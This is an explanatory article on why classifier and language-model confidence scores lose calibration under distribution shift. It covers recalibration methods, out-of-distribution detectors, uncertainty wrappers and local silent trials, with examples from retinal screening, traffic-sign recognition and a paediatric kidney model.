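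Even in diagnosis, people with the disease may differ from one place to another. Doctors refer people whose eyes already look worrying, so a referral clinic probably sees more advanced cases than a community programme. Medical researchers call the resulting change in a test's performance the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. In pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

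The same article describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only by 3.8 in people with higher pressure. A service that corrected only for prevalence would miss this difference. The correction therefore gives a good first estimate of what a score means in a new place, often a much better one than the displayed score, but it can't replace testing the score locally.

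### When the inputs change

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that a classifier may still do worse after such a change if it isn't the best possible one. A calibrated score is right on average over all the inputs that receive it, and those inputs can differ a lot from one another, so a change in the mix can make the score wrong.

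Suppose the plant-identification app gives a score of 0.80 to some close-up photographs and some distant ones, and that it gets 90% of these close-ups right but only 70% of the distant shots. If there are equally many of both, the app is right 80% of the time, so the score is calibrated. If nine in ten photographs with that score are now distant shots, the app is right only 72% of the time. If it had been right 80% of the time on both kinds, the score would have stayed calibrated however the mix changed.

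Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, turn this into an exact condition. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of the outcome for input $x$, which covariate shift leaves alone. A score $s$ keeps its meaning if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[P(y\mid x)\mid s\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[P(y\mid x)\mid s\big]$$

For calibration to stay the same, the inputs that get a given score must have the same average true probability before and after the change. This condition is weaker than requiring the inputs themselves to look the same. In the paper's example, most inputs move from one side of zero to the other, but calibration doesn't change because both the score and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero. Unchanged calibration can still be poor. In the same example, predictions with a score of 0.75 are right half the time both before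 and after the shift.

Confidence scores may still be accurate when a detector reports unfamiliar inputs. Users can learn more by checking whether some groups of inputs get the same score but differ in accuracy, and whether the shares of those groups have changed. The tool's maker can look for such groups by breaking down its validation results by group within each band of scores.

A common repair is importance weighting. The maker weights the old cases so that their mix resembles the new one, then recalibrates. If distant photographs made up 1% of the validation set and are now half of what the app receives, each one counts fifty times. In a set of 500 photographs, five would then carry half the total weight. Dong and colleagues note that large weights make the result unstable. The method also can't correct for distant photographs if the validation set has none.

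Their alternative trains the classifier to satisfy the condition above, using new inputs without labels. It does better on that problem, but it needs an extra component, trained on the old labelled data, to estimate the true probabilities. Those estimates may be poor for inputs unlike any in the old data.

### When the right answer changes

Neither repair works under concept shift. The journey planner learned its times before the new bridge opened. Its old eight o'clock trips average about forty minutes however heavily you weight them, but the drive now takes twenty-five. You could put more weight on Sunday trips, which perhaps took twenty-five minutes, but you would only know to do that after timing some new trips.

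Reweighting can even make a prediction less accurate, as it would have with EuroSCORE, which predicts mortality from heart surgery. The average predicted mortality rose because later patients had more risk factors, but actual mortality fell, presumably because care improved. Weighting the early patients to resemble the later ones would have produced a higher prediction, further from the actual rate.

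The hospital would have needed recent outcomes to know the new death rate. It could then have scaled down everyone's predicted odds of death to match that rate. This would have corrected the average, but the predictions would have been right for each kind of patient only if better care had cut everyone's odds by the same factor. Concept shift is also hard to notice, because the inputs and scores may look the same as before.

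### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The calibration methods makers use most often weren't designed for any of these shifts. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant $T$. The maker chooses the $T$ that gives the highest overall probability to the right answers in a held-out set. With two classes, $T=2$ turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75, while a $T$ below one makes scores more extreme. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the value of $T$, so temperature scaling can't correct for label shift, which in the screening example requires moving 0.50 to 0.08.

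An ensemble averages the scores of several models trained separately, often on the same data but from different random starting points. If three models give a diagnosis probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's score is 0.75. The models should produce similar scores on familiar inputs and different scores on unfamiliar ones, so that the ensemble's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. But if they all make the same mistake, its confidence can stay high.

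*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to correct for label shift on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, retinal photographs and endoscopy. The researchers calibrated and tested the networks on data with balanced classes, then drew new test sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling. It stayed close to zero when they also added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration cases by the ratio of new to old prevalence. Compared with no recalibration, this combined method reduced expected cost, a measure of the harm from wrong decisions, by 25% on average.

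The method needs no labelled images from the new site, and it still worked when the researchers supplied slightly wrong prevalences. However, they created the shift by resampling each dataset, so diseased images looked the same before and after. A real hospital may also have different cameras and patients, and Godau and colleagues consider a final check on local data indispensable. Recalibration seems to be rare in practice. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned it.

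### Image classifiers under shift

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling often failed under even moderate shift. The models have changed a good deal since then.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on images affected by real changes in conditions rather than on artificially corrupted images. The changes included differences in how hospitals stained tissue samples, mammograms from another make of scanner, and wildlife cameras in new places. The task closest to the screening example was grading diabetic retinopathy, where the equipment, the location and the prevalence of the disease all changed at once.

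The best-calibrated classifiers started from foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets before adapting them to a task. Averaging three classifiers improved calibration further with every calibration method tested. When conditions changed, calibrating each classifier before averaging worked better than calibrating afterwards.

For single classifiers, the most effective method was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for medical images. The textures presumably made the scores more cautious in general, which would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. The researchers saw this trade-off in the retinopathy task, among others. In ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse under shift as well. A maker who wants good scores in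 unknown conditions may therefore have to accept worse ones in the validated conditions, and a user who looks only at the validation study would see the worse scores but not the benefit elsewhere.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older model. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

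The researchers then tested the models on 95 damaged versions of the photographs, with effects such as fog, blur and compression at five levels of severity. As in earlier research, the older models' calibration error rose with the damage, but the newer models' error fell. The newer models' confidence scores had been too low to begin with, so as their accuracy dropped, it moved closer to those scores. The pattern was the same on about 10,000 new photographs that other researchers had collected using ImageNet's original procedure, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

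Temperature scaling removes that cushion. It raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. It also raised ConvNeXt's calibration error on a set of especially difficult photographs, although it still helped two of the older models there. So a maker can improve calibration in a validation study while making the scores worse for a user whose conditions are very different.

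Counting on this robustness in medicine would be risky. Hekler and colleagues adapted some of the models to four kinds of medical image and tested them on damaged photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error again grew as accuracy fell, in both new and old models. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the models' design. This fits with Roschewitz and colleagues' results if foundation models start out better but still get worse under shift.

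Training a model on more relevant images doesn't reliably keep its confidence scores accurate when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on satellite and aerial images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added. Some of the models had been trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. On clear images, the two groups had almost the same accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy), with ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under moderate cloud, ECE averaged 0.400 for the specialised models and 0.241 for the general ones.

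The researchers had fitted the temperature on 400 clear images, as a maker without cloudy examples would have to. This did not improve calibration on cloudy images, where the specialised group's ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 and the general group's from 0.241 to 0.251. Ensembles of five helped somewhat, but less reliably as the cloud thickened. For one model, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. A third method, which replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process (a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions), roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

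Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, where cloud covered the whole scene. No model could be expected to answer correctly on some of those images, but a useful confidence score would have fallen with accuracy. Instead, almost all the models became overconfident. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of images barely improved accuracy on the rest, so a rule that sends low-scoring images to a human would have let most of the errors through.

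Calibration on clear images also gave little indication of which models would be well calibrated under cloud. The models' rankings by calibration on clear images and at the middle level of cloud were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. The cloud was simulated, and the researchers trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so fully retrained models might behave differently. A buyer would struggle to find out, because none of 152 papers presenting such models reported a measure of calibration.

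### Language models outside their training tasks

A language model's stated confidence can go wrong in similar ways. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models from Cohere to state their confidence in their answers to mathematics problems. Each model gave one number before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewarded the model for matching the first number to the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the second to whether that particular answer was right.

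The researchers then tested the models on other kinds of questions. GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that these models nearly always got wrong. The table shows the results for the second number, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Questions | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | Accuracy, 30B model |
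|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.028 | 78% | 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 38% | 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 63% | 0.111 | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 5% | 0.399 | 5% |

The researchers used the mathematics test to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures in the first row probably make the models look slightly better calibrated than they are. Even so, the smaller model's error was about three times as large on GPQA and TriviaQA as on the mathematics test, and ten times as large on SimpleQA. The larger model kept its calibration on GPQA but was worse calibrated than the smaller one on TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

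The training clearly brought some improvement in calibration outside mathematics. Before it, the smaller model's ECE was 0.419 on GPQA and 0.720 on SimpleQA. But although the confidence scores were lower after training, they were hardly better at separating wrong answers from right ones on GPQA, where AUROC was 0.584 before and 0.585 after, not far above chance.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets. On mathematics, the smaller model with swapped targets had a lower ECE than the original, 0.024 against 0.028. On SimpleQA, its ECE was higher, 0.529 against 0.296. Someone choosing between the two models by their mathematics results would have picked the one that was much worse calibrated on SimpleQA.

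Those are fairly small models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* compared frontier models on questions where the evidence was easy to find and questions where it was buried. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol was highly overconfident in both conditions, by almost the same amount. When it gave an answer a confidence score of 90 or more out of 100, it was right 82.9% of the time with easy-to-find evidence and 81.4% of the time with buried evidence, at almost the same average confidence. It gave only five answers a score below 90 when the evidence was buried, and one of those was right. A user could measure a steady error like that once and allow for it, but two versions of one task are weak evidence that the error would stay steady elsewhere.

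A model's overconfidence doesn't seem to stay the same when it moves from ordinary question answering to research mathematics. In the conjecture study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated chances of success added up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. It often mistook a promising reduction of a problem for a near-complete proof. In one case it gave itself a 90% chance, but the work came down to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. A correction for overconfidence based on ordinary question answering would have been far too small. The comparison between the two settings is loose because the model chose the conjectures itself and was forecasting its success, not judging finished answers.

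### Whether the problem is shrinking

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, which is usually safer than being overconfident.

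But newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. It was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words in well-known texts, but slightly underconfident about things it had no way of knowing, so its calibration would change with the mix of questions. Later models have also had trouble with unusual tasks, such as naming the author of a text.

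Image classifiers are improving too. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that removes fine detail from some training images, because classifiers tend to rely on textures that vary between sites. The method also blocks changes during training that would worsen calibration on ordinary images, to avoid the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, it reduced calibration error by 40% without any data from the new hospital. It requires retraining the model, so only the maker can use it.

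The problem seems to be shrinking overall, mostly for large models in conditions that resemble their enormous training sets. That is encouraging for makers, who can choose better starting models and training methods, but less helpful to a clinic with one particular product and an untested camera. The clinic can't tell from a general trend whether its product is among the better ones, and the satellite and mathematics experiments suggest that it can't tell from good calibration in the validated conditions either.

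## Detecting inputs outside the validated conditions

A clinic that can't trust its confidence scores in new conditions may still be able to detect inputs from outside the validated conditions and treat them differently, whatever their scores. Researchers have built many detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in the training and validation data. The simplest detector treats a low confidence score as a warning.

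### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

A classifier's score reflects how clearly an input fits one known class over the others, not whether it fits any of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence. Familiar inputs can also get low scores when they are ambiguous.

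*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well low confidence works as an alarm on a small robot car. The car drove around an indoor track about 20 metres long. A neural network used one camera image at a time to estimate the chance that the car would still be safely on course up to 50 frames later. The researchers then darkened the scene, blurred the images, added noise to the steering and throttle commands, or delayed the processing.

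The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second column shows how well the network distinguished safe moments from unsafe ones. The other two columns show how well a signal distinguished images recorded in the changed condition from normal images.

| Condition | Predicting safety | Detecting the change from low confidence | Detecting the change from reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
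| Normal | 0.944 | – | – |
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.534 | 0.899 |
| Blur | 0.774 | 0.538 | 0.798 |
| Steering and throttle noise | 0.763 | 0.537 | 0.813 |
| Processing delays | 0.756 | 0.557 | 0.809 |

The network's predictions became much worse under the changed conditions, but its confidence scores almost completely failed to reflect this. A random image from those conditions had a lower confidence score than a random normal image only about 54% of the time. Reconstruction error, which the next part explains, separated the two groups far better.

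This test used one small network on one track. Li and colleagues note that the plain softmax score still competes with more elaborate detectors on standard benchmarks, so low confidence can sometimes be useful. But they found that larger models and more training data don't remove the basic problem, because the score still compares the known classes with one another.

### Checks on metadata

The most direct detector compares facts about each case with the sheet of validated conditions. A clinic with iPredict-DR could turn the sheet into rules such as "the camera is a DRSPlus" and "the patient is at least 22". Software would read the camera model from the image file and the age from the patient's record, and flag any case that broke a rule. A car's software can check its location, speed and the weather in the same way.

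Such an alarm shows which condition failed, and the clinic can easily test whether the rule works. The rule also works when the input looks ordinary. The hip-fracture model relied on patterns in one hospital system's routine, so a rule that checked which hospital an X-ray came from would have been more useful than examining the X-ray closely.

But rules miss anything that nobody recorded or thought of. A photograph taken with the right camera but a scratched lens passes every check above. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also points out that limits set for a whole system don't always match the inputs its model handles well. The paper treats metadata checks, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and detectors of the model's errors as complementary, and tests all three on software that finds the runway in images from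 a landing aircraft.

### Distance and reconstruction error

Other detectors work from the input itself. Just before its final layer, an image classifier has converted each image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $f(x)$. Developers compute the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features normally vary. For a new image, they measure the distance to the nearest class average:

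$$d(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. The developers then choose a threshold, for example one that only 5% of familiar images exceed.

This distance can miss outside images because the classifier learned its features for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. With networks trained on a much larger collection, using only the most helpful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the outside images, and the best choice for one set of outside images made detection worse on others. A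 clinic that tuned such a detector to flag images from camera B might make it worse at flagging images from camera C.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Developers train the autoencoder only on normal images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. Mao and colleagues averaged the error over several recent frames so that a brief flicker in exposure wouldn't set off an alarm.

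Their autoencoder was part of a world model, a network that also predicts how the scene will change as the car moves. The researchers built another score from the uncertainty of these predictions and patterns in the steering. They expected to need it for steering faults and delays, which leave each image looking normal at first. Alone, it had an average AUROC of only 0.588, and adding it to the reconstruction error raised the average from 0.830 to 0.834. The faults sent the car off course, so the camera soon recorded unfamiliar views. Retinal screening has no such feedback, because a wrong result for one patient doesn't change the next patient's photograph.

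Reconstruction error works best for detecting changes in appearance. It can miss ordinary-looking objects in an unusual arrangement, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) therefore proposes checking inside the model and discarding a prediction if the internal features it normally depends on are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

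### Shifts that leave every input looking normal

Detectors that examine one input at a time miss some kinds of distribution shift. A batch test, which compares a group of recent inputs with the earlier data, can detect some of these.

| Detector | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Unreliably | No | No |
| Metadata rules | If a rule covers the change | If a recorded fact, such as the type of clinic, goes with it | Only if someone knows of the change and writes a rule |
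| Feature distance | If the classifier's features differ | No | No |
| Reconstruction error | If the appearance changes | No | No |
| Batch test | If the batch is large enough | Often, but other changes can look the same | No |

Under label shift, any single photograph from the community could have come from the referral clinic, so checking photographs one at a time would not reveal the shift. But the proportion of people with the disease differs between the two settings, which changes how many people the system flags. With the sensitivity and specificity from the screening example, it would flag about 11 of every 50 people in the referral clinic but only three or four of every 50 in the community. Someone tracking the proportion of people flagged would notice the drop.

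A new camera could also change that number, and detectors that check single inputs reveal similarly little about causes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image. An alarm therefore doesn't show how to fix the confidence scores.

Concept shift can occur even when the mix of inputs stays the same. For example, people may ask a journey planner for the same trips after a new bridge opens, so no test of their requests can reveal that the drive has become shorter.

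### The Fraunhofer uncertainty wrapper

In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed a way to combine several of these checks. An uncertainty wrapper is software added around an existing model to estimate the chance that the model's current output is wrong, without using the model's own confidence score. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty.

| Source | Example in traffic-sign recognition | How developers estimate it |
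|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The model confuses two signs in a clear image | Its error rate in tests |
| Input quality | Rain or a dirty lens obscures the sign | Error rates for groups of images with similar defects |
| Scope compliance | The car has left the country for which the developers tested the model | The probability that the current use is outside the validated conditions |

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how to build an uncertainty estimator. Developers choose quality factors that people can understand, such as rain, and find a way to measure each, perhaps with a rain sensor. A decision tree then uses these factors to sort images into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain dry daytime images, and another night images taken through a dirty lens.

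Next, the developers count the errors in each group on fresh images that represent the intended scope. They then use an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence, because the raw rate might be low by luck. For example, if the model makes no errors on a group of 200 independent images, the upper limit at 99.9% confidence is still about 3.4%. This limit covers uncertainty from both model fit and input quality. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) separates the two by attributing to data quality whatever uncertainty model fit doesn't explain.

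For scope compliance, the wrapper can compare the car's GPS position with the border, or measure how similar current inputs are to the development data. The result is a probability $p_{\text{out}}$ that the model is outside its scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how such a probability combines with an upper limit $u$ on the error rate inside the scope:

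$$P(\text{error})\le u\,(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}$$

The formula counts every output outside the scope as an error. Kläs and colleagues make this assumption because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it. If a clinic took 5% of its photographs with an untested camera, it couldn't guarantee an overall error rate below 5%, however good the software was. The true rate might be much lower, but the clinic would have no evidence for that.

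One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The target is for it to miss a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time, with 99.99% confidence. If the car never leaves the scope, fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images of stop signs are enough to meet the target. If 0.05% of uses are outside the scope, because the car crosses into France or a sign has a new design, only about 0.15% is left for errors inside it.

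A GPS check recovers some of the loss. If half of the uses outside the scope are trips abroad and the check detects 99% of those, the share of uses that are outside the scope and undetected falls to about 0.025%. The component can then miss about 0.17% of signs inside the scope. Kläs and colleagues base such estimates on past vehicle locations and expert judgement, and let $p_{\text{out}}$ grow over time as signs and streets change.

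*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested a wrapper that estimates how likely a traffic-sign recogniser is to be wrong. The test used real photographs of German signs with nine kinds of added defect, including rain, haze and motion blur. The recogniser got 7.9% of single images wrong, and 5.6% when it took a majority vote over successive images of the same sign. The wrapper also used the history of each sign, such as how many earlier images had given the same answer. It put 65.9% of cases in a group with an upper limit of 0.72% on the error rate, at 99.9% confidence.

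So the wrapper could identify a large group of outputs that were much safer than average. But the 99.9% is probably too high, because the calibration images came from only 392 series of photographs. The researchers reused each series 28 times with different defects, and errors on images of the same sign tend to occur together. They also left out scope compliance, since all the images were within scope. If 1% of uses were out of scope and went undetected, the formula would raise the limit from 0.72% to 1.7%.

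The decision tree can also make the estimated uncertainty jump between nearly identical inputs. Gerber and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector whose estimated uncertainty might change sharply when a person is 15.1 metres away instead of 14.9. Averaging many trees makes the change smoother but the estimate harder to explain. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies a wrapper to numerical medical data rather than images.

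### Measuring scope compliance from batches

GPS can show that a car has left Germany, but there is no such instrument for many other conditions. SafeML, a method that can fill this gap, compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a feature such as brightness, let $F(x)$ be the share of images with a value of $x$ or less. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

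$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{training}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\rvert$$

If 30% of the training images but 80% of the recent ones are below some level of brightness, $D$ is at least 0.5.

The original method raised an alarm when the distance passed a threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, convert the distance into an expected error rate instead, which a wrapper can use. The procedure has four steps:

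1. Store the distribution of each feature in the training data.
2. Make calibration batches with a growing share of damaged images, and record each batch's distance from the training data and the model's error rate on it.
3. Fit a curve that gives the expected error rate for each distance.
4. In use, collect a batch of recent inputs, measure its distance and read the expected error rate from the curve.

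Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates this with batches of 50 images. The developers calibrated the curve for a traffic-sign model on images with damage such as blur and fog. Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs got estimates between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers got estimates between 0.88 and 1.00. The high estimates are about right, since a traffic-sign model can't correctly classify a house number.

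A second test used a model that detects people in everyday photographs. The method estimated error rates between 0.01 and 0.15 for familiar batches and between 0.43 and 0.47 for batches of city street scenes, again separating every batch. But the test didn't compare the estimates for street scenes with the model's actual error rate there, so they are better evidence that the images had changed than that the model would be wrong 44% of the time. The curve depends on the damage used for calibration, and a new camera could produce the same distance as fog but affect accuracy very differently.

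Batch tests also take time. On simulated driving data, Farhad and colleagues needed 120 inputs for a reliable comparison with one distance calculation and 140 with another. A clinic that screens 20 people a day would need a week to collect 140 photographs. One bad photograph among many good ones would hardly change the distance, so the clinic would still need a check on individual images.

### How often an alarm is right

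Inputs usually come from within the validated conditions, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of outside inputs and falsely flags 5% of the rest. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outside, it correctly flags 95 of those 100 and falsely flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

| Share of inputs outside | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
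|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |

If five alarms in six are false, staff may soon stop taking them seriously. When 1% of inputs are outside the validated conditions, reducing the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would make about half the alarms correct. A rule that reads the camera model from the file might almost never raise a false alarm, which is another reason to use such rules wherever possible.

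The share of photographs that trigger an alarm can be more informative than any single alarm. If a clinic switched entirely to a camera that this detector flagged as unfamiliar, that share would jump from about 6% to 95%, and the clinic could tell that something had changed without knowing which earlier alarms were false.

A detector that flags 95% of inputs from outside the validated conditions and 5% of the rest must have an AUROC of at least 0.90. That would be considerably better than the detector in the robot-car experiment, where Mao and colleagues' best combination averaged 0.834.

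### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In their example, an image classifier was right 93.7% of the time on ordinary photographs and 80.4% of the time on brightened versions. A perfect detector of brightened photographs would reject about four right answers for every wrong one, and it would accept all the errors on the ordinary photographs.

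Some researchers would judge a detector by how many of the model's errors it rejects and how many right answers it lets through. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detectors' thresholds, uses the same standard. This makes sense for a developer with labelled images, but a clinic with a new camera has none from that camera, so it can't yet measure how many errors a detector would catch on the camera's images.

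The clinic may also have reasons to care about unfamiliar inputs that turn out to be harmless. If the instructions exclude camera B, using it can be a breach even when the software gives the right answer for every patient. And until someone tests camera B, the clinic has no evidence that its photographs are harmless. Guérin and colleagues' argument is strongest against treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the answer is right, since familiar inputs produce errors too.

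### Limits on detecting the unknown

A detector is also validated only under certain conditions. Its developers can measure how often it falsely flags familiar inputs, but they can measure detection only on the kinds of outside input they thought to try. Kläs and colleagues conclude that nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for advanced detectors. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the safety calculation. They do include the GPS check in the calculation, because past data can show how often it works. The 95% in the example above would need the same caution as the advanced detectors if it came from tests with blur and fog.

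Detectors can work on changes they weren't designed or trained to detect. Mao and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on normal driving, yet its reconstruction error detected all four changed conditions fairly well. It is unclear when to expect detectors to work on such changes.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some settings, no method that learns only from familiar examples can get close to the best possible detector for every kind of outside input, even as the number of examples grows. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), explains that one obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from inside or outside the validated conditions. No rule that uses only the image can always classify such an image correctly. Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap,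 but it is learnable under certain conditions, for instance when outside images clearly differ in content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, although they also prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and outside inputs doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. They show that it becomes learnable if outside inputs are always more than some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a familiar example and reject the rest. It will never accept an outside input, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more examples. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data often have properties like this.

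House numbers and traffic signs probably look different enough for a distance cutoff to separate them. But photographs of the same eye from two cameras may differ less than photographs of two patients from one camera, and in that case no cutoff can separate the cameras. A rule that reads the camera's name from the file doesn't depend on how different the photographs look.

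## Validating again for the new conditions

A clinic can read from the file which camera took a photograph. To learn how well the software works with that camera, it needs patients whose true condition it knows, so it has to repeat the validation locally:

1. Fix the software version and write down which results would be good enough.
2. Run the system on local patients with the local equipment, without showing its output to anyone who treats them.
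3. Find out the true outcome in each case by a method that doesn't use the score.
4. Measure how well the scores rank the cases and how well calibrated they are.
5. If necessary, recalibrate the scores or reset the threshold.
6. Test the adjusted system on fresh cases.
7. Start using the system, and keep measuring.

### Silent trials

Researchers usually call such a test a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, also call it a "silent evaluation" or "shadow trial". They consider the lack of local evidence about performance a major gap in medical AI.

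*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial, on 150 new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it predicted a blockage in every kidney.

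The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Testing the model on images exported and converted for research might never have revealed this fault.

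The 0.85 came from the same cases the researchers had used to find the problem, so they retrained the model on all the data and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients. Two versions of the model ranked the kidneys well, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92, but the threshold was still off. The researchers had aimed for a sensitivity of 90% and got 97% or more, with a specificity of just over 50%. At that threshold, the model would have raised a false alarm for almost half of the kidneys without a blockage.

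Hiding the predictions from surgeons also keeps the predictions from influencing the outcomes used to check them. Here, the outcome was whether the child eventually had surgery. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have decided to operate because of a high score, and the prediction would then have counted as correct.

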